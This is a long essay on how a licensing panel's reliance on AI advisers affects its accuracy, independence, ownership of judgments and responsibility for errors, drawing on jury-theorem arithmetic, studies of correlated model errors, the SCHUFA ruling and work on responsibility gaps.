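The panels should agree before the trial how much worse a wrong licence is than a wrong refusal, so that nobody can choose the ratio afterwards to suit the result. If members reject enough wrong advice to outweigh the right advice they also reject, they should keep the final decision on safety grounds. If they mostly reject good advice, there is a case for giving the system a counted vote on the building. If they accept almost everything, the panel should stop presenting their vote as a safeguard against the system's mistakes.

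## What happens when members depend on the same AI

A panel member who follows an AI system more accurate than she is will make fewer mistakes. But if most of her colleagues follow the same system, the panel may make more mistakes than before. Condorcet's theorem assumes independent errors, meaning that one member's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more likely. Members who follow the same system tend to make the same mistakes.

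### Five members and one adviser

Suppose each member of the licensing panel now judges buildings correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. The panel decides by majority, so it is right when at least three members are:

- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%;
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%;
- all five are right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%.

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which members are right. The total is 83.7%.

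If all five members follow the same AI adviser on every building, and it is right 80% of the time, each member's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But their votes always match, so the panel is right only when the AI is, and the panel's accuracy falls by almost four percentage points, to 80%.

The panel can do better with the same AI if members vote before they see its verdict and use it only to settle 3 to 2 votes. Four or five members are right in 52.8% of cases. The vote splits 3 to 2 in another 44.1%, and the AI is right in 80% of those, which adds 35.3% and makes the panel right 88.1% of the time. The panel gains because the AI replaces its least reliable decisions, the 3 to 2 majorities, which are right only 70% of the time. Weighting votes by log-odds would give the same rule, since this AI's vote would count for about 1.6 members' votes.

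| How the panel uses the AI | Chance that the panel is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 83.7% |
| One member copies it | 86.3% |
| Two members copy it | 84.7% |
| Three or more members copy it | 80.0% |
| Members vote first, and the AI decides 3 to 2 splits | 88.1% |

The first member to copy the AI helps the panel, because her vote becomes more accurate and is still independent of the other four. Once a third member copies it, the AI's answer decides the panel's vote. The third member's own accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the panel's falls by nearly five. If the ministry judges members on their individual records, each has a reason to copy the AI.

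These figures assume two possible answers, equally bad mistakes, no discussion, and an AI whose errors are independent of the members' errors. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a building that divides the members may be hard for the AI too. If the AI were right in only 65% of the split cases, the vote-first rule would be right 81.5% of the time, worse than voting without the AI. Copying an AI that is right 90% of the time beats voting without one, and if the AI is right more than about 94.5% of the time, copying it also beats using it only for 3 to 2 splits.

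### Votes with a common cause

A panel of five might try to keep its votes independent by banning discussion and voting in secret. This stops members from influencing one another, but a briefing they have all read still influences every vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such an influence a common cause. Other examples are a shared method, a lying witness and a hot meeting room.

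Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, worked out how much of Condorcet's theorem still holds under these conditions. They assume that members' errors are independent once the common causes are fixed, so two people who read the same briefing may still misread it independently of each other. A case is easy if the evidence makes each member more likely to be right than wrong, and hard if the evidence misleads, making each member more likely to be wrong. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right in easy cases and almost certain to be wrong in hard ones, so its accuracy approaches the share of cases that are easy rather than 100%.

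The result also holds when members think about the AI's advice instead of copying it. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. When it is right, each member is right 90% of the time, and when it is wrong, each member spots the mistake 40% of the time. One member alone would be right 80% of the time, a panel of five about 86%, and an assembly of 101 only a little over 80%. Five members already get nearly all the easy cases right, where the AI is right too, so adding more people mostly makes the group less likely to overturn the AI's mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that larger groups can do worse for this reason even when most cases are easy. Adding members helps correct the AI's mistakes only if each member is more likely than not to spot them.

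Deference doesn't always destroy independence, however. *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) describes two voters who defer to the same non-voting opinion leader. The leader is right 80% of the time, and each voter agrees with the leader 60% of the time and is right 60% of the time. Both voters are right in 36% of cases, which is exactly what independence requires (0.6 × 0.6). This depends on the voters choosing well when to follow the leader. A voter who agreed with the leader in a random 60% of cases would be right only 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4).

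In this example, the two voters are always both right or both wrong when the leader is wrong. Their votes remain independent overall only because this is finely balanced by how seldom they make the same mistake when the leader is right. Estlund also gives a general rule that deference does not by itself make votes dependent if all the accuracies and rates of agreement are above one half and voters are right at least as often as they agree with the leader.

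Members who nearly always follow the same AI will find it hard to be more accurate than the AI and still be independent of each other. Suppose the AI is right about 80 buildings out of 100, and each member departs from it on only ten. To be right about 90, a member must make all ten departures on buildings the AI got wrong. Independence would also require any two members to both be right about 81 buildings, which means the 80 the AI got right and only one that both members corrected. Skilled members would probably overlap more than that, because they would catch the same obvious mistakes. They would still improve the panel's decisions, but the panel would gain less from having five of them than if they were independent.

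*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that the jury theorem can fail when an opinion leader is reliable. When it fails, adding voters no longer pushes the group towards certainty, but the group may still be more accurate than it was without the leader. The failure is therefore not by itself a reason for the panel to choose a worse adviser.

### How often different models make the same mistake

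The panel could give each member a different AI system, which would help if the systems made different mistakes. Researchers have begun to measure whether they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. On a leaderboard covering 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if wrong answers had been selected at random. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

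Random guessing is a low baseline, because a well-written wrong option attracts people as well as machines, so the figures don't prove that the models share a defect. But if a panel takes a vote among AI systems, shared mistakes make the result less reliable, whatever their cause.

Asking a second model to check the first has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues had some models mark other models' answers, each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

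In a more recent example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer to 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. The paper attributes the result to correlated errors. Giving weaker models an equal vote may also have contributed, but a body that has never tested its models doesn't know which is best.

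Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall in step. If n equally good forecasts have errors with correlation r, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

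n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

However, Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The figure therefore shows that averaging these three models helps little, but it does not measure how far they share misconceptions. The models also date from 2024.

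Spiro also tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Forecasters' predictions moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth over time. This is weak evidence that the models had no influence, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Before ChatGPT, the forecasters' errors across five subject areas already resembled the models' errors. Five areas are too few to establish much, but a resemblance would be unsurprising, since the models learned from human writing. If the resemblance is real, the 88.1% for the vote-first rule is too optimistic, because the AI would tend to fail on the same buildings as the members.

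### Panels of AI advisers

Suppose the panel does find AI advisers whose errors are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that adding more of them makes the majority more reliable but also makes visible splits, with at least two advisers on each side, more common. With 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split about 61% of the time.

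For K advisers who are each right with probability p, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of a visible split is

1 − p^(K−1)(p + Kq) − q^(K−1)(q + Kp).

The two subtracted terms cover the cases where at most one adviser is wrong and the cases where at most one is right. Both shrink towards zero as K grows, so a split becomes nearly certain.

Whether splits become more likely than a correct majority depends on p, each adviser's accuracy. With many advisers, each additional one multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)) and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p. The two factors are equal when p is 0.8. At or above that accuracy, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below it, a split becomes at least as likely once there are enough advisers, starting at 6 for 60% accuracy, 14 for 70% and 32 for 75%. More frequent splits don't mean that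 the advice has become worse, because a panel can be both split and correct.

Someone who sees that the advisers are split may still doubt advice that is probably right. Some doubt is reasonable, because a narrow majority is less likely to be right than a wide one. When 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall, but in only 84.5% of cases when they split 8 to 6. A system that shows its user a divided vote should also explain how often the majority is right in such a vote.

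When advisers tend to make the same errors, their agreement is harder to interpret. If five independent advisers are each right 80% of the time and all agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. If the five are in effect copies of one system, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. The user sees five matching verdicts in both cases. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing the advisers' actual rate of disagreement with the rate expected if they were independent. A lower rate than expected, after allowing for easy questions and unequal skill, is a sign of shared errors.

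In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people made predictions with one, three or five AI advisers. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant would reoffend, and others whether someone would want a second date. Each participant answered 50 questions, first alone and then with advice. Every adviser was right on exactly 70% of the questions.

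People with three advisers did better than people with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The reoffending task showed no clear difference. People with five advisers did not do significantly better than people with one on any task.

In the three-adviser groups, people were more likely to follow advice when it was unanimous, whether it was right or wrong. Depending on the task, people who started with the right answer kept it in 21% to 42% of cases when all three advisers were wrong, but in 60% to 75% of cases when only two were. With five advisers, advice improved people's accuracy when the advisers split 4 to 1, but not when they split 3 to 2.

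The advisers were simple decision trees, with explanations written by a language model. Each participant decided alone, whereas a committee could divide up the advice and discuss it. But the experiment gives no reason to expect that buying advice from more AI systems will keep improving decisions. The panel would do better to test candidate systems on old files, look for two or three that make mistakes on different buildings, and combine their results by a fixed rule.

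### Losing the skill to check

The calculation so far treats members' own accuracy as fixed, but people may get worse at a task they often do with AI help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel, and compares examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

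The fall is more worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, so some other change at the time may have caused it. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, including those done with AI, in the second, so the doctors may have found less because they were busier. Separating these explanations would require a randomised trial with a longer follow-up.

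A similar loss of skill would remove most of the panel's advantage. If members' accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, the accuracy of the vote-first rule would fall from 88.1% to 79.8%, slightly below that of the AI alone. Someone who compared the panel with the AI at that point might wrongly conclude that the members had never added anything.

The panel would also lose the warning that a close vote gives. When five independent members are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote is right 98.6% of the time, a 4 to 1 vote 92.7% and a 3 to 2 vote 70%. The chair can tell from the margin which buildings need a second inspection. If everyone copies the AI, every vote is unanimous and right 80% of the time, and the minutes no longer show which cases are doubtful.

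Auditing the AI also becomes harder. If members always see its advice first, the panel stops collecting unaided judgments to compare with that advice. After five years, the panel may not be able to tell whether its members would have caught the AI's mistakes, or whether the last update made the advice worse.

If members wrote down their votes before seeing the AI's verdict, the panel would keep this record and members would get regular practice, but they might still lose some of their skill. Doctors at the Polish centres performed nearly half their examinations without AI in the second period, and their results still fell. The panel should therefore test its members on old files with known answers, the same way it tests the AI.

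### Can a group know what none of its members can justify?

Suppose the AI reports that a roof is sound, all five panel members accept the report, and the roof is in fact sound. It still isn't obvious that the panel knows the roof is sound. The physicists in Hardwig's example could say "we know" although no single author had all the evidence for their article. Each part presumably had an author who could defend it. But if the AI's finding rests on patterns inside a model that nobody can interpret, the members can't put together the grounds for it by pooling what they understand.

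The philosopher Alexander Bird has argued that a scientific community can know a result that all its members have forgotten, as long as anyone who needs it can still find it in the journals. Jennifer Lackey, who also studies group knowledge, objects that a forgotten result cannot guide what the community does. The panel is in almost the opposite position, because its members remember the conclusion and act on it, but the reasons for it may not exist anywhere in a form they could read.

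One answer is that they don't need those grounds. People can know the temperature from a thermometer without understanding how it works, because someone has checked that thermometers of that kind are accurate. If the AI was right about 950 of 1,000 past buildings, the panel has a reason to believe the AI's report, and any member can state that reason.

An AI's good record may not be enough for the panel to know that a given report is true. Someone who holds one of 1,000 lottery tickets has excellent reason to think it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. Similarly, the panel may be entitled to 95% confidence in the AI's reports without knowing that this roof is sound. The panel can come closer to knowing if the AI points to a load calculation that an engineer then checks.

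The record also gives the panel reason to trust the AI only on buildings like those in the test. Someone has to notice when a building is different, such as a clinic with an unusual timber roof that the test didn't cover. If no member still has the skill to do that, the panel has less reason to trust each report, even if the AI is as accurate as before on ordinary buildings.

### The comparison with human experts

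Committees shared experts long before they had AI. If one structural engineer advises every member, her mistake can lead them all to the same mistake. A second engineer wouldn't be fully independent of her, since both learned from similar textbooks and follow the same building codes. A committee may gain by switching from a shared engineer to a shared AI if the AI is right more often.

But dependence on an engineer is usually easier to see, because members who have heard one engineer speak know that they have one expert opinion. If C, D and E each consult the same chatbot at home, the chair may count their views as three independent opinions. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated evidence as independent. The panel can reduce this risk by asking members to record which system they consulted and what they thought beforehand.

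An AI system can also advise far more groups than one engineer can. If a panel rejects an owner's clinic, she may hire another engineer, apply elsewhere or appeal. But if the new engineer, the next panel and the appeal body all use the same model as the first panel, they may repeat the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues simulated something similar in hiring, with up to 20 employers filling the same job and each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a language model chosen at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. This shows that an applicant's chances may vary little from one employer to the next, even when the employers use different models. The gap doesn't measure error, because many of the applicants who got no interview may have been poor candidates whom any sensible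 employer would reject.

A vendor's update can also change the advice to hundreds of panels on the same day, whereas engineers change their minds one at a time. If the update corrects a fault, every panel benefits at once. But somebody has to find the fault first, and a panel is more likely to notice it if its members judge each building before they see the AI's answer.

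## When a conclusion shaped by AI is the group's own judgment

Suppose the licensing panel's minutes read "the panel finds the staff competent", but an AI system examined the staff records and the five members only signed. Even if the staff are competent, the minutes may mislead readers about who assessed them. Attribution means treating a judgment or act as that of a particular person or group. It matters to the clinic's owner because the law entitles her to a decision by the body that Parliament chose. Attributing a judgment to a group doesn't necessarily mean blaming the group, since its own judgment can be an honest mistake.

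An AI system can supply an answer that the panel's aggregation procedure treats like a member's judgment although no member made it. Four tests could show whether the conclusion is still the group's:

- Authorisation: the group validly adopted the procedure that produced the conclusion.
- Endorsement: the members accepted this particular conclusion.
- Reasons: they accepted it for reasons they can state.
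- Revision: the group could and would change the conclusion if those reasons failed.

### A case for each test

Suppose the panel votes in January to let an AI system renew the licences of clinics with clean records, and in June the system renews the licence of a clinic that no member has heard of. If the law allows this arrangement, the panel authorised the renewal even though nobody endorsed it.

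In July, the secretary brings the panel 40 recommendations, each with a score, and the members approve them all in one vote. One recommendation is to refuse a clinic that scored 55. The members have endorsed the refusal, but they can't tell the owner what is wrong with her clinic. If they have tested the system, they can say that it is usually right. That gives them a reason to trust the score, much as Hardwig's layperson has a reason to trust an expert, and it would satisfy a weak version of the reasons test. A stronger version requires a ground on which the panel may lawfully refuse, such as an unsafe building.

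In August, the system reports that a head nurse's registration has lapsed. The members agree that a clinic needs a registered head nurse and refuse the licence for that reason. A week later, the owner proves that the nurse had renewed in time. If the panel has no power to reopen the case, it can't revise its conclusion. If it can reopen the case but the members reply that the score was low anyway, the registration was probably never their real reason. To pass the revision test, they would have to look at the file again and license the clinic if they found no other ground for refusal.

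A group can also pass a later test while failing an earlier one. If the panel checks a sample of automatic renewals every month and reverses the bad ones, it can revise decisions that no member endorsed. It also can't always be necessary for members to endorse the conclusion. In the three-premise version of the contract case, each judge rejects a different premise, so all three would clear the defendant. A court that votes on each premise still holds him liable, and lawyers would call that the court's judgment. It seems fairer to require a majority either for the conclusion or for each premise it follows from.

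The test a group has to pass depends on what it claims. "The system renewed this licence under the panel's January policy" means only that the renewal was authorised, and it may be accurate. "The panel is satisfied that the staff are competent" implies that the members considered the staff and had reasons for their view.

### Treating the whole organisation as the author

A broader approach would make authorisation nearly sufficient. Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, proposes that we assess a text written with a language model as the product of one organised group, which includes its people, its tools and the procedure that connects them. Readers then don't have to separate the human sentences from the machine's. Ferreira's example is a mock news report by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which described unicorns with four horns.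 If a person corrected the number and let the model continue, the two could produce a text that the model had failed to produce alone.

Ferreira takes the conditions for such a group from Stephanie Collins. The group needs its own procedure for settling its goals and roles consistently and partly on moral grounds. Agents must fill those roles, and each must have some influence over the group's decisions, be committed to following them and know enough about them to do so. The software can be one of the group's resources, so it doesn't have to meet the conditions itself. A company's leaders and the staff who write its statements count as one group for this purpose.

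This works well for public statements. A company shouldn't be able to disown a false sentence in its annual report because a model drafted it. But an organisation can issue a statement without holding the judgment it expresses, just as a person can sign a contract without reading it. Even on Ferreira's reading of the conditions, people must influence the form and content of what the group does. They probably don't if a model drafts the panel's findings and software publishes them before anyone reads them. The unicorn example also depends on someone noticing the mistake, and newer models make fewer such obvious mistakes.

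### When AI answers one of the panel's questions

Suppose the members vote 3 to 2 that a building is safe and let an AI system judge whether the staff are competent. Under premise-based voting, the AI's answer then decides whether the clinic gets its licence. If the members had found the building unsafe, they would have refused the licence whatever the AI answered. So if a panel finds 90 out of 100 buildings safe, the AI decides 90 of the licences, even though the members voted on all 100 buildings.

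The panel never asks for the members' views about the staff, but they may still have them. Suppose their views are the same as in the first example, where A, B and C think the building is safe, and A, B and D think the staff are competent. The results of the four tests then depend on the AI's answer.

| Test | AI answers yes, and the clinic opens | AI answers no, and the clinic stays shut |
|---|---|---|
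| Authorisation | Passes if the law lets the panel hand over the question | The same |
| Endorsement of the result | Fails, because only A and B want the clinic open | Passes, because C, D and E want it shut |
| Reasons | Partly passes: each premise has three supporters, but the panel adopted only the one about the building | Fails, because only C and E share the official ground |
| Revision | Depends on whether the members can reopen the AI's answer | The same |

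The refusal looks more like the panel's own judgment than it is, because three members are content with it and it may pass without objection at the meeting. But D wants the clinic shut because of the building, which the panel has officially found safe. If the owner appeals and proves that her staff are competent, the refusal loses its official ground, and D's objection to the building appears nowhere in the reasons. When the answer is yes, the clinic opens against the wishes of three members. That can happen without AI too, but then the members have at least voted on both premises.

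Perhaps more often, panel members give a question to an AI system because they have no view on it. They can then defend their own finding about the building, but can only report the system's finding about the staff. An accurate decision letter would say that the panel found the building safe and relied on an AI system for the finding about the staff.

The panel can make more of the judgment its own without repeating the AI's work. It could define competence in advance, for example as current registration and no open disciplinary case, and have the system report any failure to meet that standard. The members could check, dispute and vote on such a report. If the system instead scored the staff's competence out of 100, the panel would also be letting the system determine what counts as competent.

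### When a ranking decides who reaches the interview

AI can also narrow a group's choice before anyone meets. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied a municipality considering a commercial AI recruitment tool. They interviewed its staff and the vendor, then mapped which information reached whom at each step.

For senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each graded the CVs on a four-point scale, then met to choose a shortlist. Personality tests, interviews and reference checks followed, and the hiring manager made the final choice. The AI tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The municipality could use it in three ways.

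| Use of the tool | What people do before the interviews | Whom the tool can exclude without a person looking |
|---|---|---|
| Intake only | Grade the CVs and meet to choose a shortlist | Candidates who miss a mandatory requirement |
| Ranking for the meeting | Meet to choose a shortlist, with AI scores in place of their own grades | Candidates who miss a mandatory requirement |
| Automatic cut-off | Nothing | Also everyone ranked below the cut-off |

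In the second arrangement, people arrive at the meeting without having assessed the candidates. Brännström and colleagues expect them to lean towards the ranking, because accepting it takes no effort, while overriding it means going through each candidate's detailed scores. In the third arrangement, the interviewers make a real choice, but only among the people the tool has let through.

Suppose 200 people apply and the cut-off lets through ten. The manager interviews all ten, chooses one for good reasons and would change her mind if the references were bad. Her conclusion that this person is the best of the ten meets all four tests. But she has not judged whether this person is the best of the 200. The municipality authorised the 190 rejections made by the cut-off and sends the letters in its own name, but no person there considered any of those candidates. The manager can't correct a wrong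 rejection unless she learns of it.

Reading some of the excluded applications would help. If 19 of the 190 deserved an interview, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 66% of the time, and a sample of 30 would about 97% of the time. The manager could then lower the cut-off or stop using it. She would still not have judged every candidate, but she would have her own grounds for relying on the ranking or rejecting it.

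People can also mistake human judgments for AI output. The vendor sent a minority of candidates' answers to outside human evaluators, but the tool didn't show recruiters which ones. A recruiter who dismissed a low score as a machine's error might have been overruling a human evaluator. After the assessment, the vendor had to disclose which candidates had been scored by people.

The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so the analysis shows what each arrangement would allow, not how staff behaved. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the assessment.

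### When a credit score is itself a decision

The EU's highest court has considered a similar problem in lending. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

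Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court considered whether Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, applied to SCHUFA's scoring. It read "decision" broadly and held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because the score played a "determining role" in lending. The decision was solely automated because SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. Its effect was also significant, as Article 22 requires, because banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, according to the German court that referred the case.

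The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information.

The result depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a bank weighed the score against payslips and often lent to people with low scores, the score might not count as a decision. The court didn't set a percentage, and it left open whether the bank's refusal was also an automated decision. Under the ruling, the bureau and the bank may therefore each have made a decision that creates obligations to the applicant.

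A bank that adopts such a procedure and has an employee sign each refusal could pass the first two tests. The judgment is based instead on what usually happens after a low score. But that pattern doesn't quite show whether the employee would ever depart from the score. If the scores were very accurate, an employee who checked each one carefully would still refuse almost every applicant with a low score.

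National regulators and courts have looked more closely at what the human reviewer could do. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a Portuguese university that planned to use software to score how likely students were to be cheating in online exams, with professors deciding whether to investigate. In 2021, the Portuguese regulator rejected the university's claim that this made the decisions human, because the professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores and might simply confirm them. The same year, the Spanish regulator reached the opposite conclusion about Caixabank, whose employees used customer profiles but made their own judgments about credit and prices. It still fined the bank €6 million for other data protection failings.

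Mike also cites a stricter standard from the legal scholar Sarra, under which an organisation would have to show that a person intervened in the particular case in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this standard would fail a reviewer who studied the file carefully and agreed with the score. The revision test is more reasonable here because it requires that she would have decided differently if the file had given her reason to.

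A later ruling strengthened the right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to Mike, the court held that people must receive an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. If a company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests. An explanation helps the customer contest the result, but it doesn't make the assessment the phone company's own judgment.

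### How conditions disappear before approval

Boards and panels often approve conclusions that other people have prepared. Hill (2026) argues in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that the final decision can lack good grounds even when everyone involved has done competent work. This happens when conditions and doubts disappear as one document is turned into another, which Hill calls qualification attrition. For example, an analyst may find that a plan is best if demand holds up and a particular supplier remains available, but the board may read only that the plan is best. "Formation–authorisation gap" is Hill's term for the difference between the grounds a sound decision needs and those its approvers can see, understand and challenge.

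Suppose the panel's AI adviser reports in January that a clinic's staff are competent provided that two nurses complete their registration by March. The secretary shortens this to "staff competent", and the members approve the licence because they believe the records are in order. In April, one nurse is still unregistered. The members would be willing to reconsider, but none of them knows there was a condition to check. Their conclusion fails the revision test because the summary left out the condition, even though they are honest and have the power to reopen the case.

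Hill requires more than a signature from the person approving a decision. That person must know the relevant uncertainties and have a real chance to change, limit or refuse the decision, but doesn't have to understand how the model works. A board that has seen an opaque system's test results and known limits may be missing much less of what it needs to know than a board that never receives the good explanations another system produces.

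Hill also accepts that executives can exercise their authority in advance by approving the objectives and thresholds for a class of decisions. The panel could defend its automatic renewals this way if the members knew the system's limits when they voted in January, because they would then have judged the policy, though not each clinic.

The article offers a theory but does not test it. Hill suggests experiments that would keep the analysis the same but vary whether its conditions reach the person who approves it. In the meantime, the panel could list every condition separately in the minutes and name someone to check each one by a given date.

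### What outsiders need to see

A signature tells an outsider very little about which tests a decision passes. The panel's records would need to contain:

- For authorisation, the resolution that allowed the system's use, the questions it covers, and the version in use that day.
- For endorsement, the vote on each question, which answers came from the AI system, and which applications it removed before the meeting.
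- For reasons, what the members thought before seeing the output, the output as they saw it, including any conditions, and the grounds they adopted.
- For revision, who can reopen the case, on what evidence, and how earlier requests ended.

A single file can show that the panel had the power to revise a decision, but you need many files to tell whether it would use that power. If owners have disproved the stated ground for 30 refusals and the panel has never changed its mind, its stated grounds probably don't explain its decisions.

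Even detailed records can omit what someone reviewing an appeal needs to know. Brännström and colleagues imagine an appeals officer who sees that a candidate answered most questions well but received low scores. She can tell that something is odd, but not whether software or a person gave the scores, or why. Outsiders can also question the people who approved a decision. Hill suggests that researchers ask these people for the decision's main grounds and conditions, then compare their answers with the documents that led up to it. An auditor could do the same with the panel.

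Keeping such records takes time, and members may write less candidly if they expect an appeal body to read their first thoughts. The panel could keep the fullest records only for refusals and a random sample of approvals.

Human groups often fail these tests too. Boards approve consultants' papers they have barely read, and Hill notes that conditions disappeared from reports long before AI. In the municipality, nobody formally recorded why the shortlisting meeting chose its candidates, and Brännström and colleagues concluded that the existing logs could not show how a decision was reached. Giving the meeting an AI ranking would have made its decision partly traceable, but it would also have made it harder for the manager to justify choosing one candidate over the others.

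It would be unfair to reject AI for failing tests that nobody applies to people, but the reasons test matters more when a conclusion comes from outside the group. If E distrusts a head nurse and can't say why, her distrust may be a poor basis for a decision, but it is still the judgment of someone legally appointed to decide. An unexplained AI score is no member's judgment until a member adopts it. The same is true of an engineer's report that the members sign without reading, so the panel should record its reliance on consultants in the same way as its reliance on AI. After the assessment, the municipality introduced new routines for logging its informal decisions, including those that involve no AI.

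## Who answers when the decision is wrong

Suppose the licensing panel approves a clinic after its AI adviser reports that the roof is sound, and the roof falls on a patient in the first heavy snow. Even if the approval was the panel's own judgment, it isn't clear who should answer for the injury. The patient may want whoever was at fault to admit it, someone to pay for her treatment, and the panel to stop approving roofs like this one, and she may need different people for each.

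### Knowledge, control and machines that learn

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person is responsible for an act only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets these conditions. An operator who uses the machine as its maker specified accepts responsibility for the results, but the maker is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as specified. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

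A machine that keeps learning after it is sold doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody in the building told it to ignore the 34th floor. The mistake needn't be a defect, because systems that learn by trial and error are bound to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for such a mistake, and calls this the responsibility gap.

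The argument is weaker than it first appears, because people can know that a system will make mistakes without knowing which ones. If tests show that the panel's adviser is wrong about one roof in twenty, the members know the risk they are taking even though they can't predict that this roof will fall. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without adequate warnings. List goes further and denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators. Many AI advisers also stay fixed between updates, so the panel can test each version. A responsibility gap remains only when people tested the system properly, had good reason to accept the remaining risk, and could not have prevented the harm.

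### Many hands

Organisations had trouble assigning blame long before they used AI. In 1980, Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* named the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and willed.

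Several people could have contributed to the roof's collapse. An engineer at the AI vendor left timber roofs out of the test set, a ministry buyer didn't ask what the test covered, the panel's secretary cut a warning from the summary, and five members approved the licence in three minutes. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which at least some of them are responsible, but for different features of it. The collapse is more likely a case of fragmentation, since the engineer can answer for the test and the secretary for the summary, although neither can answer for everything.

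Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the supposedly new responsibility gap is always one of two older problems. If an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should think of it as part of a responsible collective agent, much like a company. If it isn't a moral agent, or is one that can't bear responsibility, only people can be held responsible, and the difficulty is that there are many of them, which is known as the problem of many hands. The full article, *Uncovering the gap* (2025), keeps these two options.

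This is useful advice for an investigator, who should look for the vendor's engineer and the secretary before declaring a gap. But the reduction may not cover every case. One engineer could design, train, carefully test and use a system alone, with no company involved, and still be surprised by what it does. Llorca Albareda does identify some things that are new about AI, namely that people now have to answer for large databases and training criteria, and that the systems are spreading into more and more places.

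### Whether control is what is missing

Some philosophers think the gap doesn't exist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that it is incoherent to say that blame is fitting for what an artificial agent, such as a machine or a company, has done but that no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, someone can attribute it.

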